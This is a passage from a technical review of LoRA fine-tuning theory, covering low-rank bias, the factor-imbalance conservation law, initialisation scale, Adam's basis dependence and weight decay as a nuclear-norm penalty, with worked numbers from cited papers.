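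Products of three or more matrices mostly avoid this, because every entry depends on the shared middle factor. Shin and Yun proved that, for their family of starts, such products approach rank one as the start shrinks, unless every factor starts as a multiple of the identity. This settles, for that family, a question that had been open even for the two-by-two diagonal. An adapter has no middle factor, but a fine-tuning loss normally depends on all the entries of $X$ at once, so it seems unlikely to split cleanly into separate problems.

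A related result may matter more in practice. Shin and Yun first trained two-factor products on a disconnected set of entries, then added enough entries to connect it. The products did not become low-rank, even though training on the same entries from a small initialization would have produced low-rank ones. The second round of training started from the large, high-rank matrix that the first had produced.

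### Beyond gradient flow on linear problems

According to *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the mathematical theory of emergent low rank is almost entirely limited to linear networks, which are products of matrices. In the paper's experiments on nonlinear image classifiers, training substantially changed only a small share of the singular values of a late layer's weights. For an adapter inside a language model, the growth argument near $X = 0$ still applies, but the theorems about later stages assume a convex $f$, and a language model's loss is not convex in $X$.

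A more immediate problem is that the theory covers gradient descent, not Adam. Rotating the columns of $A$ and $B$ together leaves $X$ unchanged, and gradient descent makes the same updates to $X$ with or without the rotation. Adam does not, because its separate step size for each weight depends on the arbitrary choice of columns.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured the effect by recovering 40-by-40 matrices of rank three with nine optimisers. The four whose updates rotate with the matrix factors, including gradient descent, had a recovery error (the distance to the true matrix divided by that matrix's size) of at most 0.313 on every seed. The five that rescale weights separately, including Adam, always had an error of at least 0.337. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a hundredfold range of learning rates. When Singh gradually replaced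 Adam's separate scales with a single shared one, the error fell steadily from 0.570 to 0.201.

Rotation is only part of the explanation. Shampoo, which preserves the rotation symmetry, did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes with fixed damping, and a sign-based method that breaks the symmetry recovered the target almost perfectly when Singh lowered its step size slowly enough. Still, rotation also matters in LoRA adapters, where Adam drove two rotated copies of the same starting point apart at the first step, while methods that preserve the symmetry kept them together. The low-rank bias of gradient descent is therefore a weaker guide to real adapters than the mathematics alone would suggest.

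## Is the standard adapter start small enough for this bias to act?

The greedy, strongest-first pattern appears when both factors start tiny. An adapter's update starts at zero because $B$ does, but the random factor $A$ starts with entries of ordinary size. The pattern therefore depends on how large $A$ is compared with the update that training has to build, and a conservation law makes that comparison exact.

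### What gradient flow keeps constant

Under gradient flow without weight decay, the two factors follow

$$\dot A = -\nabla f(X)\,B, \qquad \dot B = -\nabla f(X)^{\mathsf T}A.$$

The product rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,A^{\mathsf T}A = -B^{\mathsf T}\nabla f(X)^{\mathsf T}A - A^{\mathsf T}\nabla f(X)B,$$

and exactly the same expression for $B^{\mathsf T}B$. The difference $A^{\mathsf T}A - B^{\mathsf T}B$, called the imbalance, therefore never changes. Nothing in the argument depends on the loss, so it holds for a language model as well as for a toy problem. Ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the imbalance by a term proportional to $\eta^2$ at each step, which is negligible for small steps.

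Since $B$ starts at zero, the imbalance equals $A_0^{\mathsf T}A_0$, where $A_0$ is the starting value of $A$. At every later time

$$A^{\mathsf T}A = A_0^{\mathsf T}A_0 + B^{\mathsf T}B.$$

Suppose $A_0^{\mathsf T}A_0 = cI$, meaning that the columns of $A_0$ are perpendicular and each has squared length $c$. Then every singular value $\sigma$ of $X$ is a product $ab$ of matching singular values of $A$ and $B$, with $a^2 - b^2 = c$. Solving for $b$ gives

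$$b^2 = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{c^2+4\sigma^2} - c\right).$$

If $\sigma$ is much smaller than $c$, then $b$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt c$ and $a$ barely changes. If $\sigma$ is much larger than $c$, the two factors end up nearly equal, as they do when training starts from a tiny initialization.

### The standard start in numbers

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, whose attention matrices have 768 columns. They drew the initial entries of $A$ uniformly between $-\sqrt{15/768}$ and $\sqrt{15/768}$. A uniform variable between $-h$ and $h$ has variance $h^2/3$, which is $5/768$ here, so a column of 768 entries has a squared length of about 5. Independent random columns of this length are nearly perpendicular, so $A_0^{\mathsf T}A_0$ is about $5I$. For a rank-8 adapter, the eigenvalues of $A_0^{\mathsf T}A_0$ lie roughly between 4 and 6.

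An update with a singular value of 0.5 then needs $b \approx 0.22$, and the matching singular value of $A$ rises by 0.5%, from 2.236 to 2.247.

The usual library start is smaller. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.peft.lora* fills $A$ with a function called Kaiming uniform and sets its slope parameter to $\sqrt5$. The function draws from a range of half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+(\sqrt5)^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{3}{768}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{768}},$$

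which makes the squared length of a column $1/3$, a fifteenth of the value above. Kim and colleagues also call their start the standard Kaiming uniform one. Their bound is what this formula gives if $\sqrt5$ replaces the whole first square root, so there may be a slip in their table or their code. If the code made the ordinary library call, their real start was the smaller one.

Libraries also multiply the adapter's output by a constant $\kappa$. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* defines $\kappa$ as a setting called alpha divided by the rank, or by the square root of the rank in a "rank-stabilized" variant. If we write $X = \kappa AB^{\mathsf T}$ and absorb $\sqrt\kappa$ into each factor, the equations keep their form, but training runs $\kappa$ times faster and the effective imbalance becomes $\kappa c$. For a singular value of 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

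| Start | Effective imbalance | Length of $B$ needed | Growth of $A$'s singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, $\kappa = 1$ | 5 | 0.22 | 0.5% |
| Library default, $\kappa = 1$ (rank 16, alpha 16) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 44% |
| Library default, $\kappa = 2$ (rank 8, alpha 16) | 0.67 | 0.37 | 18% |
| Library default, $\kappa = 4$ (rank 16, alpha 16, rank-stabilized) | 1.33 | 0.20 | 6% |

For a singular value of 0.05, $A$'s singular value changes by only about 1%, even under the library default with $\kappa = 1$. So the same start can be large for a fine-tuning task that needs a small weight update and fairly small for one that needs a large update.

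The conservation law does not hold under Adam. Gradient descent moves $A$ slowly at first because the gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$, which is still small. Adam rescales each weight's step, so from the second step on it moves the entries of $A$ about as far as the entries of $B$. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred steps in a consistent direction shift an entry by about 0.01. A typical entry of $A$ has size 0.02 with the library default and 0.08 with the larger start, so Adam can change $A$ noticeably in the time that gradient descent would barely move it.

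### Training on fixed random features

If $A$ hardly moves, then $X \approx A_0B^{\mathsf T}$. The frozen matrix $A_0$ compresses the layer's input to $r$ random combinations of its entries, and training only fits the linear map $B$ on top of them. The update then follows

$$\dot X = -A_0A_0^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla f(X),$$

which is ordinary full fine-tuning with every gradient projected onto a random $r$-dimensional subspace and multiplied by $c$. He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, write the adapter update this way, as a sum of full gradients passed through the random factor, and describe the adapter as a compressor of gradients. In their formula the scaling constant appears squared.

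This is close to the kernel regime, in which a model stays near its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. Two distinct approximations are involved. One treats the network's output as linear in $X$, and the other treats $X$ as linear in the adapter's weights. Zheng and Proutiere (2026) make both in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*. They write each factor as its starting value plus a change and drop the product of the two changes. At the standard start, this leaves only $A_0$ times the change in $B$. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the training problem is then also convex and has no spurious minima, but this explanation doesn't depend on a preference for low rank.

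The drawback is that the adapter may be unable to express the best update. Zheng and Proutiere calculate the resulting gap exactly for the squared loss. Full fine-tuning in the kernel regime removes the part of the model's error that its gradients span, while the adapter removes only the part that its smaller set of gradients spans. The distance between the two models' predictions on the training data is the length of the part that full fine-tuning removes and the adapter does not.

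Fixed features also remove the greedy order. With the squared loss $\frac12\|X-M\|_F^2$ and a target $M$ whose left singular vectors lie in the span of $A_0$, every singular value has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-ct}$ of the distance to its target by time $t$. For $c = 5$ and targets of 4 and 1, the exact equation gives half-times of 0.13 and 0.14. When the stronger value reaches 99% of its target, the weaker one is at 0.95, whereas it was still near zero at that point from the tiny start in the previous section.

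Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, solve an example in which the low-rank preference disappears completely. They show that gradient flow is the same whether each step updates the two factors together or one after the other, and then apply it to a loss that depends only on the trace of a square matrix, $\frac12(\mathrm{tr}(M - X))^2$. From the standard start, the adapter converges to

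$$X = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{\|A_0\|_F^2}\,A_0A_0^{\mathsf T}.$$

The loss is zero, but the update has rank $r$, with all $r$ singular values nearly equal when the matrix is much wider than $r$. A rank-one matrix would also give zero loss. Shrinking $A_0$ doesn't change the update, because the scale of $A_0$ cancels out of the formula. The gradient at zero is a multiple of the identity, so there is no strongest direction for greedy learning to fit first.

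The result agrees with the 2017 nuclear-norm conjecture. The nuclear norm of a matrix is never smaller than the absolute value of its trace, and this update attains that minimum, as do many others of every rank. So a small nuclear norm doesn't imply a low rank here. The update is also far from the one full fine-tuning produces, which is a multiple of the identity. By Rushka and Klabjan's formula for the expected squared distance, a rank-8 adapter on a 768-by-768 matrix ends up about ten times as far from the full update as that update is from zero.

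### When random features are not enough

Random features can fit the trace loss because it depends on a single number, but most targets require fitting more than that. The columns of a random 768-by-8 matrix span about 1% of the squared length of any direction chosen in advance, so training $B$ alone leaves about 99% of the squared loss. To reduce it further, $A$ has to turn toward the target. The conservation law allows this because it fixes the lengths of $A$'s columns but not their directions.

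Take a rank-one target $M = s\,uv^{\mathsf T}$ with unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and let $p = A^{\mathsf T}u$ and $q = B^{\mathsf T}v$ measure how far the factors point in the right directions. While $B$ is small, gradient flow gives

$$\dot p = s\,q, \qquad \dot q = s\,p - c\,q.$$

The term $-cq$ is the cost of a badly aimed $A$. Whatever $B$ does along $v$, the part of $A$ that points away from $u$ turns it into error, and training pushes back. The growing solution has the rate

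$$g = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{c^2 + 4s^2} - c\right).$$

For a tiny start this rate is $s$, as in the previous section. For a large one it is about $s^2/c$, which is slower but depends more steeply on the target's strength. With $c = 5$, targets of strength 4 and 1 grow at rates of 2.2 and 0.19, a ratio of more than 11, compared with 4 for a tiny start. The strongest-first order therefore returns and is more pronounced.

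This table shows when the update reaches half its target, for each target on its own, with a rank-8 adapter on a matrix of width 768.

| Squared column length of $A_0$ | $u$ in the span of $A_0$, $s=4$ | $u$ in the span of $A_0$, $s=1$ | $u$ in a random direction, $s=4$ | $u$ in a random direction, $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The large imbalance therefore does not settle the question by itself. If random features can fit the data, training can stop at an update that uses all $r$ directions. If they can't, $A$ has to change direction, and the update builds up one direction at a time. This seems consistent with what people see in practice. Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, say that the kernel picture is mainly relevant for fine-tuning on small numbers of examples, such as a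 few dozen, and that even there, earlier experiments found language tasks it explained poorly. A rank-8 adapter on a 768-by-768 matrix has 6,144 parameters in $B$ alone, so a few dozen examples need not force $A$ to move.

Turning can be very slow. With $c = 5$ and a target of 0.5, the half-time is about 46, compared with 0.14 if $u$ lay in the span of $A_0$. Small updates take longer to learn than large ones, which is a drawback because fine-tuning is supposed to need small updates.

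*When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* finds the same slowdown in a model of a single neuron. The target is $\phi(\omega_\star\cdot x)$ for a unit vector $\omega_\star$ and Gaussian inputs $x$. The pretrained neuron has the right direction but only a fraction $\mu$ of the right strength. The adapter adds $u\,\omega$, where $u$ is a trainable number that starts near zero and $\omega$ is a trainable unit vector that starts in a random direction. Training goes through a long search phase, in which $u$ and the overlap between $\omega$ and $\omega_\star$ both stay small, followed by a fast descent.

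For a linear neuron, the search phase follows the equations for $p$ and $q$ with $c = 1$ and $s = 1-\mu$, since $\omega$ has length one and $1-\mu$ is the strength still missing. Stronger pretraining slows this phase even when the pretrained direction is exactly right, and raising $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the growth rate by a factor of 21. This is partly because training starts closer to the solution at $\mu = 0.9$, where the initial error is 25 times lower.

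For nonlinear neurons, the paper also proves that training never leaves the search phase for some combinations of pretraining strength and activation function, and that squaring the labels can restore the escape. It also reports experiments with vision transformers pretrained on one image dataset and adapted to another (handwritten characters to clothing, and photographs of objects to house numbers). Later pretraining checkpoints were more accurate on the original task but did worse after LoRA fine-tuning. This result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of starting close, although real networks could fail to adapt for reasons that the one-neuron model leaves out.

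### Adapters inside a factorised model

So far the adapter has stood alone. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, study adapters inside a small network of two linear layers. Pretraining has found $W_2$ and $W_1$ whose product equals a matrix $Y_{\text{pre}}$, and fine-tuning must reach a new target $Y_{\text{ft}}$ by adding an adapter to each layer. Each adapter has one zero factor and one Gaussian factor with standard deviation $\alpha$. Their main theorem covers gradient flow and assumes that

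- pretraining fitted $Y_{\text{pre}}$ exactly, and the singular vectors of the two layers line up with those of $Y_{\text{pre}}$;
- the change $Y_{\text{ft}} - Y_{\text{pre}}$ has rank one and uses a pair of singular vectors that $Y_{\text{pre}}$ already has;
- the two layers have different singular values in that direction.

Under these conditions, training has an alignment phase and then a convergence phase. In the alignment phase, the adapter's directions turn toward the correct ones while its size grows from near zero, much as in power iteration. The growth rate is the strength of the required change multiplied by the singular value of a pretrained layer. The adapter whose signal passes through the neighbouring layer with the larger singular value outgrows the other. In the convergence phase, the loss falls exponentially to at most $2\alpha^{c_3}$ for a positive constant $c_3$.

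The time this takes grows only with $\log(1/\alpha)$, so a smaller start adds little training time and gives a lower final loss. Alignment improves only modestly, however. The bound on the remaining misalignment shrinks like $\alpha$ to a power between one third and one half, so making the start 10,000 times smaller tightens the bound by a factor of 22 to 100.

Xu and colleagues ran simulations with matrices of 10 and 100 rows or columns, adapters of rank 4, and values of $\alpha$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. Across thirty repetitions, runs with smaller starting values took longer to align and reached a lower final loss, as the theorem predicts. But the library default would have given these matrices entries roughly 60 to 18,000 times larger, so the theorem describes a smaller start than people use in practice.

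Xu and colleagues also propose a spectral start, which leaves $B$ at zero but builds $A$ from singular vectors of the required change and of the pretrained weights. This removes the alignment phase and splits the equations into one per singular direction, and the loss converges to zero for changes of any rank up to the adapter rank. The network first learns directions in which the required change and the pretrained weights are both strong, so its greedy order depends on what it learned before as well as on the new task. However, the spectral start depends on knowing the required change in advance, and for a real model that change can only be estimated, usually from gradients.

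Rushka and Klabjan use a similar start for plain low-rank approximation and prove that the adapter's singular values converge to the target's $r$ largest, which are the singular values of its best rank-$r$ approximation.

### Outside the kernel regime

The analysis by Dayi and Chen allows for a large update and a nonlinear network, but only in a very particular set-up. The base model has two layers, $k$ neurons and $d$ inputs, with pretrained weight vectors of length one. A teacher network has the same weights plus a rank-one change $\xi\,c\,u^{\mathsf T}$, where $c$ and $u$ are now unit vectors and $\xi$ is a known size. The student is the base model plus $\xi\,\hat c\,\hat u^{\mathsf T}$, trained on a stream of fresh Gaussian examples.

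The algorithm freezes $\hat c$ at random signs and trains only $\hat u$ by gradient descent, rescaling it to unit length after every step. When the pretrained weight vectors are perpendicular and the change is comparable in size to the whole weight matrix, about $dk^4/\epsilon^4$ steps (up to logarithmic factors) bring the squared overlap between $\hat u$ and $u$ to at least $1-\epsilon$. If the weight vectors are merely not too close to one another, the guarantee covers a smaller change, $\xi = 1$, and training takes about $dk^3/\epsilon^4$ steps. In both cases a linear approximation of the network couldn't reach arbitrarily high accuracy.

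The theorem relies on $u$ being perpendicular to all the pretrained weight vectors. Dayi and Chen give an example where this condition fails and there are several global optima. The theorem also requires $c$ to be a random vector with entries of equal magnitude, and the initial $\hat u$ to have the right sign of overlap with $u$, which happens half the time. If the sign is wrong, one can rerun the algorithm from $-\hat u$.

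The amount of training needed grows linearly with $d$ whatever the activation function, while for training from scratch it can grow as a high power of $d$. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a useful direction despite a mismatched random factor, and that pretraining helps. It is not evidence about starting from zero, because the student's update begins at its full final size, pointing in the wrong direction. It also can't show a preference for low rank, because the update has rank one by construction.

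In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a model closer to a transformer, a single attention layer with a rank-one adapter. They let the dimension $D$ go to infinity, with the number of pretraining examples proportional to $D^2$ and the number of fine-tuning examples proportional to $D$. In that limit, the effect of pretraining on the adapter reduces to a single noise level. They also find cases in which the adapted model has low test error even though the adapter has recovered the true direction poorly, because the model memorised pretraining data.

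Their theory describes the minimiser of a loss with an explicit penalty on the adapter's size, not the path training takes to reach it. Their adapter also has the symmetric form $ww^{\mathsf T}$, so it has only one factor and no imbalance. The theory helps predict how well a trained adapter generalises, but it gives almost no information about whether the start was small enough.

### How fast the gradient shrinks

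The solvable models give convergence rates for particular losses. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) gives a rate that requires only that the full fine-tuning loss $f$ has a lower bound and that its gradient changes at a limited rate. Standard convergence proofs fail because the gradient's rate of change is no longer limited when the loss is treated as a function of $A$ and $B$.

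Mu and Klabjan stack $A$ and $B$ into one tall matrix $V$ and choose the step size according to the current point. A step no larger than a constant divided by $\|V\|_F^2 + \|\nabla f(X)\|_F$ always lowers the loss. If $V$ keeps growing, the steps have to shrink, and training could stall if they shrink too fast. Mu and Klabjan show that $\|V\|_F^2$ grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so the step sizes fall no faster than $1/t$ and their sum over $T$ steps grows at least like $\log T$. The smallest squared gradient norm seen in $T$ steps is therefore at most of order $1/\log T$.

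That is extremely slow, since halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. If the factors stay bounded, the rate improves to $1/T$, the usual one for gradient descent. The conservation law $A^{\mathsf T}A = cI + B^{\mathsf T}B$ suggests that they often do. It implies $\|X\|_F^2 \geq c\,\|B\|_F^2$, so both factors stay bounded as long as the update $X$ does. A small $c$ weakens this bound, which favours a random factor that isn't tiny, at least for small steps. Neither rate depends on the adapter rank.

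Both rates apply to the gradient rather than the loss, and the bound by Wang and colleagues has the same weakness. In the slow turning phase, for the target of 0.5 with $c = 5$, the gradient has length of about 0.011 once $B$ has fitted the random features, while 99% of the original loss remains. A stopping rule based on the gradient could easily end training there. The theorem also does not establish whether the point that training approaches is a good minimum, a bad one or a saddle.

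### Starting somewhere else

Xu and colleagues tested whether the size of the random factor $A$ matters by using Adam to adapt the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They varied the standard deviation of $A$ from 1.0 down to 0.025, and smaller starts gave lower training and evaluation losses. That layer takes 2,048 inputs, so the library default would be about 0.013, half the smallest value they tried. The experiment shows that starting much larger than usual is harmful, but they did not test whether starting smaller than usual would help.

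Other methods set the adapter's direction at initialisation and let the update start away from zero. He and Fan first train the full weights for 64 steps with a memory-saving optimiser, average the gradients, and restore the pretrained weights. They then compute the singular value decomposition of the averaged gradient and build both factors from its leading directions, which in effect replaces the alignment phase. Each factor gets the square roots of the singular values, so the two have equal Gram matrices ($A^{\mathsf T}A = B^{\mathsf T}B$) and the imbalance is exactly zero.

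On five language-understanding tasks with the T5-Base model, their method averaged 88.62, 0.85 points above LoRA-GA, an earlier method that uses the gradient only at the pretrained weights. It beat the strongest competing method by 1.03 points on school mathematics problems and by 0.87 on programming problems. The method also gives different layers different ranks, so not all of that gain comes from the starting values.

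Zheng and Proutiere start the adapter in the low-rank directions that would bring the adapted model's predictions closest to those of full fine-tuning. These are the leading directions of the gradient after correcting for the curvature of the loss. The paper reports faster convergence and better results on standard language benchmarks than existing variants.

The adapter can also start with a non-zero product without changing the model. Zheng and Proutiere point out that LoRA-GA subtracts the starting product from the frozen weights, so the model's effective weights still start exactly at their pretrained values. The two factors can therefore be balanced and well-aimed from the start. The improvements are small, but they suggest that starting the update at exactly zero is convenient rather than necessary, and that much of the slow progress from the standard start goes into finding the right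 direction for $A$.

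## Does weight decay push adapters toward low rank?

Initialisation has only a limited effect on the rank of a trained adapter update. Kim and colleagues attribute the rest of the bias toward low rank to weight decay. Their claim rests on the exact result that penalising the squared entries of the two factors is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm of their product. How far this carries over to real adapters depends on the optimiser, the strength of the decay and the length of the run.

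### Why a penalty on the factors is a nuclear-norm penalty

Write the singular value decomposition of the update as $X = USV^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one and $S$ holds the singular values on its diagonal. For any factors with $AB^{\mathsf T} = X$,

$$\|X\|_* = \mathrm{tr}(U^{\mathsf T}AB^{\mathsf T}V) \;\leq\; \|U^{\mathsf T}A\|_F\,\|V^{\mathsf T}B\|_F \;\leq\; \|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F \;\leq\; \tfrac12\left(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right).$$

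The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because projecting a matrix onto the columns of $U$ or $V$ can't increase its Frobenius norm, and the third because $(\|A\|_F-\|B\|_F)^2$ is never negative. Choosing $A = US^{1/2}$ and $B = VS^{1/2}$ makes all three equalities, and is possible whenever $A$ and $B$ have at least as many columns as $X$ has non-zero singular values. The nuclear norm of $X$ is therefore the smallest value that half the sum of the squared entries of $A$ and $B$ can take for a fixed $X$.

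For the matrix with rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, the nuclear norm is 6. Taking $A = X$ and $B = I$ costs 11, and the balanced factors cost exactly 6. It follows that

$$\min_{A,B}\; f(AB^{\mathsf T}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right) \;=\; \min_{\mathrm{rank}(X)\leq r}\; f(X) + \lambda\|X\|_*.$$

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) extended this from the best solution to all local minima in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. They proved that a pair $(A,B)$ is a local minimum of the penalised adapter loss exactly when $A^{\mathsf T}A = B^{\mathsf T}B$ and the product is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm problem among matrices of rank at most $r$. Factoring the adapter therefore adds no bad minima by itself, but capping its rank still can. For example, the spurious rank-one minimum from the first section, where the adapter fits $x_{22}$ instead of $x_{11}$,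 moves to $x_{22} = 0.9-\lambda$ under the penalty and remains a local minimum for every $\lambda$ below 0.8.

This bias is explicit because the penalty changes the loss. A low-rank update can therefore be optimal even if it fits the training data worse than a high-rank one.

### What the penalty does to singular values

With the squared loss $\frac12\|X-M\|_F^2$, the problem splits into a separate problem for each singular value. For a singular value $s$ of $M$, minimising $\frac12(\sigma-s)^2+\lambda\sigma$ over $\sigma \geq 0$ gives $\sigma = \max(s-\lambda,\,0)$. This operation, called soft-thresholding, lowers each singular value by $\lambda$ and sets any smaller than $\lambda$ to zero.

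If the target is the same matrix, with singular values 4 and 2, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ reduces them to 3 and 1, and the rank stays at 2. A penalty of $\lambda = 2.5$ reduces them to 1.5 and 0, so the best update is the rank-one matrix with every entry equal to 0.75. Weight decay applied to $X$ itself, as in full fine-tuning, would divide both values by $1+\lambda$, so neither would reach zero. Kobayashi and colleagues also make this comparison, and in their run with five-by-five matrices, each singular value fell linearly to zero as $\lambda$ grew.

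The penalty that removes the weak direction also shrinks the strong one. The best rank-one approximation of $M$ keeps the singular value 4 in full, while the penalised solution reduces it to 1.5. A large enough penalty stops the adapter from learning anything. In the one-number example with target $s$, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues $\lambda+s$ and $\lambda-s$, so the origin changes from a saddle into a minimum once $\lambda$ exceeds $s$. For a general loss, this happens when $\lambda$ exceeds the largest singular value of $\nabla f(0)$.

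### The factors have to balance first

The half-sum of squares equals the nuclear norm only when the factors are balanced, and the standard adapter start is not. Under gradient flow with the penalty, the imbalance is no longer constant. It shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(A^{\mathsf T}A-B^{\mathsf T}B\right) = -2\lambda\left(A^{\mathsf T}A-B^{\mathsf T}B\right).$$

Kobayashi and colleagues used this to prove that the gap between the penalised loss and the nuclear-norm loss shrinks exponentially, as long as the factors stay bounded. Convergence can still be slow, since with $\lambda = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.005, the imbalance takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

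Until then, the penalty on a small singular value is much weaker than the nuclear norm suggests. If the imbalance is $cI$, growing a singular value from zero to $\sigma$ adds

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{c^2+4\sigma^2}-c\right)$$

to the half-sum of squares, which is about $\sigma^2/c$ when $\sigma$ is much smaller than $c$. That is the shape of an ordinary squared penalty, which shrinks small values without removing them. For $\sigma = 0.5$ the nuclear norm would add 0.5. The actual addition is 0.36 with the library's default start ($c = 1/3$) and 0.05 with the larger start that Kim and colleagues list ($c = 5$).

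### Ranks under full fine-tuning with the penalty

Kim and colleagues measured how a nuclear-norm penalty affects the best update when no adapter limits its rank. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 sentiment classification and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 image classification. In each model they first trained only the classification head, then the 24 query and value matrices of all 12 attention layers. Their optimiser took a gradient step and then soft-thresholded the singular values by the learning rate times $\lambda$, so a direction could survive only if the gradient kept replacing what the threshold removed. They measured each matrix's rank by normalising it and counting the singular values above $10^{-4}$, and reported the highest rank among the 24.

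| Penalty $\lambda$ | SST-2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 749 | 752 |
| 0.0005 | not reported | 23 |
| 0.001 | 107 | 12 |
| 0.003 | not reported | 4 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | not reported |
| 0.1 | 1 | not reported |

Kim and colleagues write that the rank is below the usual adapter ranks of 4, 8 or 16 for $\lambda \geq 0.001$. This contradicts the rank of 107 they report on SST-2, where the claim holds only for $\lambda \geq 0.005$.

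The table is strong evidence that the penalty lowers the rank, and weaker evidence that fine-tuning needs only low rank. Without a penalty, the updates had almost full rank by this count, but the count is strict, so an update of rank 749 may still have most of its size in a few directions. The theorems about bad minima assume that the best update has low rank, and here the penalty produced that low rank.

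The penalty also cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 so much that Kim and colleagues left the task out of their remaining experiments. The penalised solutions were no longer the ones they wanted to study. On SST-2, the other task, test accuracy fell only when the penalty was very large.

### One-way jumps in deep linear networks

Kim and colleagues cite a theorem about the noise in stochastic gradient descent to argue that weight decay also steers training away from high-rank minima. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies matrix completion with products of $L$ matrices and a penalty on all the weights. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces a matrix with singular values $s_i$ is $L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$.

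For two factors, this is twice the nuclear norm. For three, the penalty on each singular value $s$ is proportional to $s^{2/3}$, which has infinite slope at zero. A finite gradient from the data loss therefore cannot move a singular value away from zero, so the penalised loss has local minima of many ranks, including one at the zero matrix.

Wang and Jacot proved that, with a small enough penalty and learning rate, stochastic gradient descent can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but never back. A jump happens when the algorithm, by chance, draws many visible entries in a row from the same few columns of the matrix. Meanwhile, the weights for the other columns get no gradient, so decay shrinks them almost to zero, and the steep penalty keeps them there.

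In an experiment with three factors and a two-by-two matrix, the product dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Runs that branched off after the drop, with a much weaker penalty, filled in the missing entry correctly, and those that branched off before it did not. In another comparison, all five networks with four factors dropped in rank within 5,000 steps, and none of the five with three factors did.

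The theorem gives little support to the claim about adapters. An adapter has two factors, so the penalty has a finite slope at zero, and a direction that decay has removed grows back whenever the gradient of the data loss along it exceeds $\lambda$. Wang and Jacot note that with two sufficiently wide factors, the matrix-completion loss has only global minima and strict saddles, so there is no spurious high-rank minimum to escape. Separately, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not immediately cover nonlinear networks.

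Even where the theorem applies, the jumps may never happen. Wang and Jacot's lower bound on the chance of a jump to rank $r$ is $(r/d)^T$, where $d$ is the smaller side of the matrix and $T$ is of order $1/(\lambda\eta)$ for learning rate $\eta$. With $d = 768$, $r = 8$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.005$, the bound is roughly one in $10^{39{,}600}$. The true chance could be much higher, but they write that the waiting time "can easily be absurdly large". Their proof also assumes that entries are drawn independently, whereas in practice people shuffle the data and use every example once per pass.

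The jumps also do not stop at the right rank. Given unlimited time, the process reaches rank one from any starting point, so Wang and Jacot advise training long enough, but not too long.

### Forgetting old updates

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general argument, which doesn't assume linear networks or anything about the data. In a fully connected layer, each training example contributes a gradient of rank one, so a batch of $b$ examples gives a gradient of rank at most $b$. Weight decay multiplies the old weights by a factor slightly below one at every step. After $n$ steps, the weight matrix is a linear combination of the last $n$ gradients, which has rank at most $nb$, plus a shrunken copy of the weights from $n$ steps earlier. Once that copy is negligible, the matrix is close to one of rank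 at most $nb$.

Kim and colleagues adapted this to adapters. If $X = AB^{\mathsf T}$ converges during stochastic gradient descent with batch size $b$, learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, then, after scaling it to size one, it lies within $\epsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

$$\frac{b\,\log(\epsilon/4)}{\log(1-\eta\lambda)}.$$

With the paper's settings for full fine-tuning on SST-2, $b = 128$, $\eta = 0.005$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, and an allowed error of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound on rank is $128 \times (-3.69)$ divided by about $-0.00005$, or about 9.4 million. The proof in the appendix ends with slightly different constants, which give 3.8 million. A rank-8 adapter has rank at most 8 by construction, and even an unrestricted 768-by-768 matrix has rank at most 768, so the lemma doesn't restrict the rank further at these settings.

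No realistic settings make the bound useful. Even with a batch of one example and the same $\epsilon$, it falls below 8 only if $\eta\lambda$ is at least 0.37, which at $\lambda = 0.01$ requires a learning rate of at least 37. The bound is also too low for a transformer, where a query or value matrix acts on every token. Each example then contributes one rank-one term per token, as Galanti and colleagues' version allows for, so the bound is multiplied by the number of tokens per example.

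Galanti and colleagues call their bound loose. To show that it can be informative, they trained a network 10,000 neurons wide with a batch size of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.008, but the bound fell below the width only for errors of 0.3 or more. Their experiments support the direction of the effect much better than its size. In image classifiers trained from scratch, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay all lowered the rank of the weights, and without decay the batch size had little effect on rank. They found only a marginal effect on generalisation.

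### Why AdamW's decay is a different penalty

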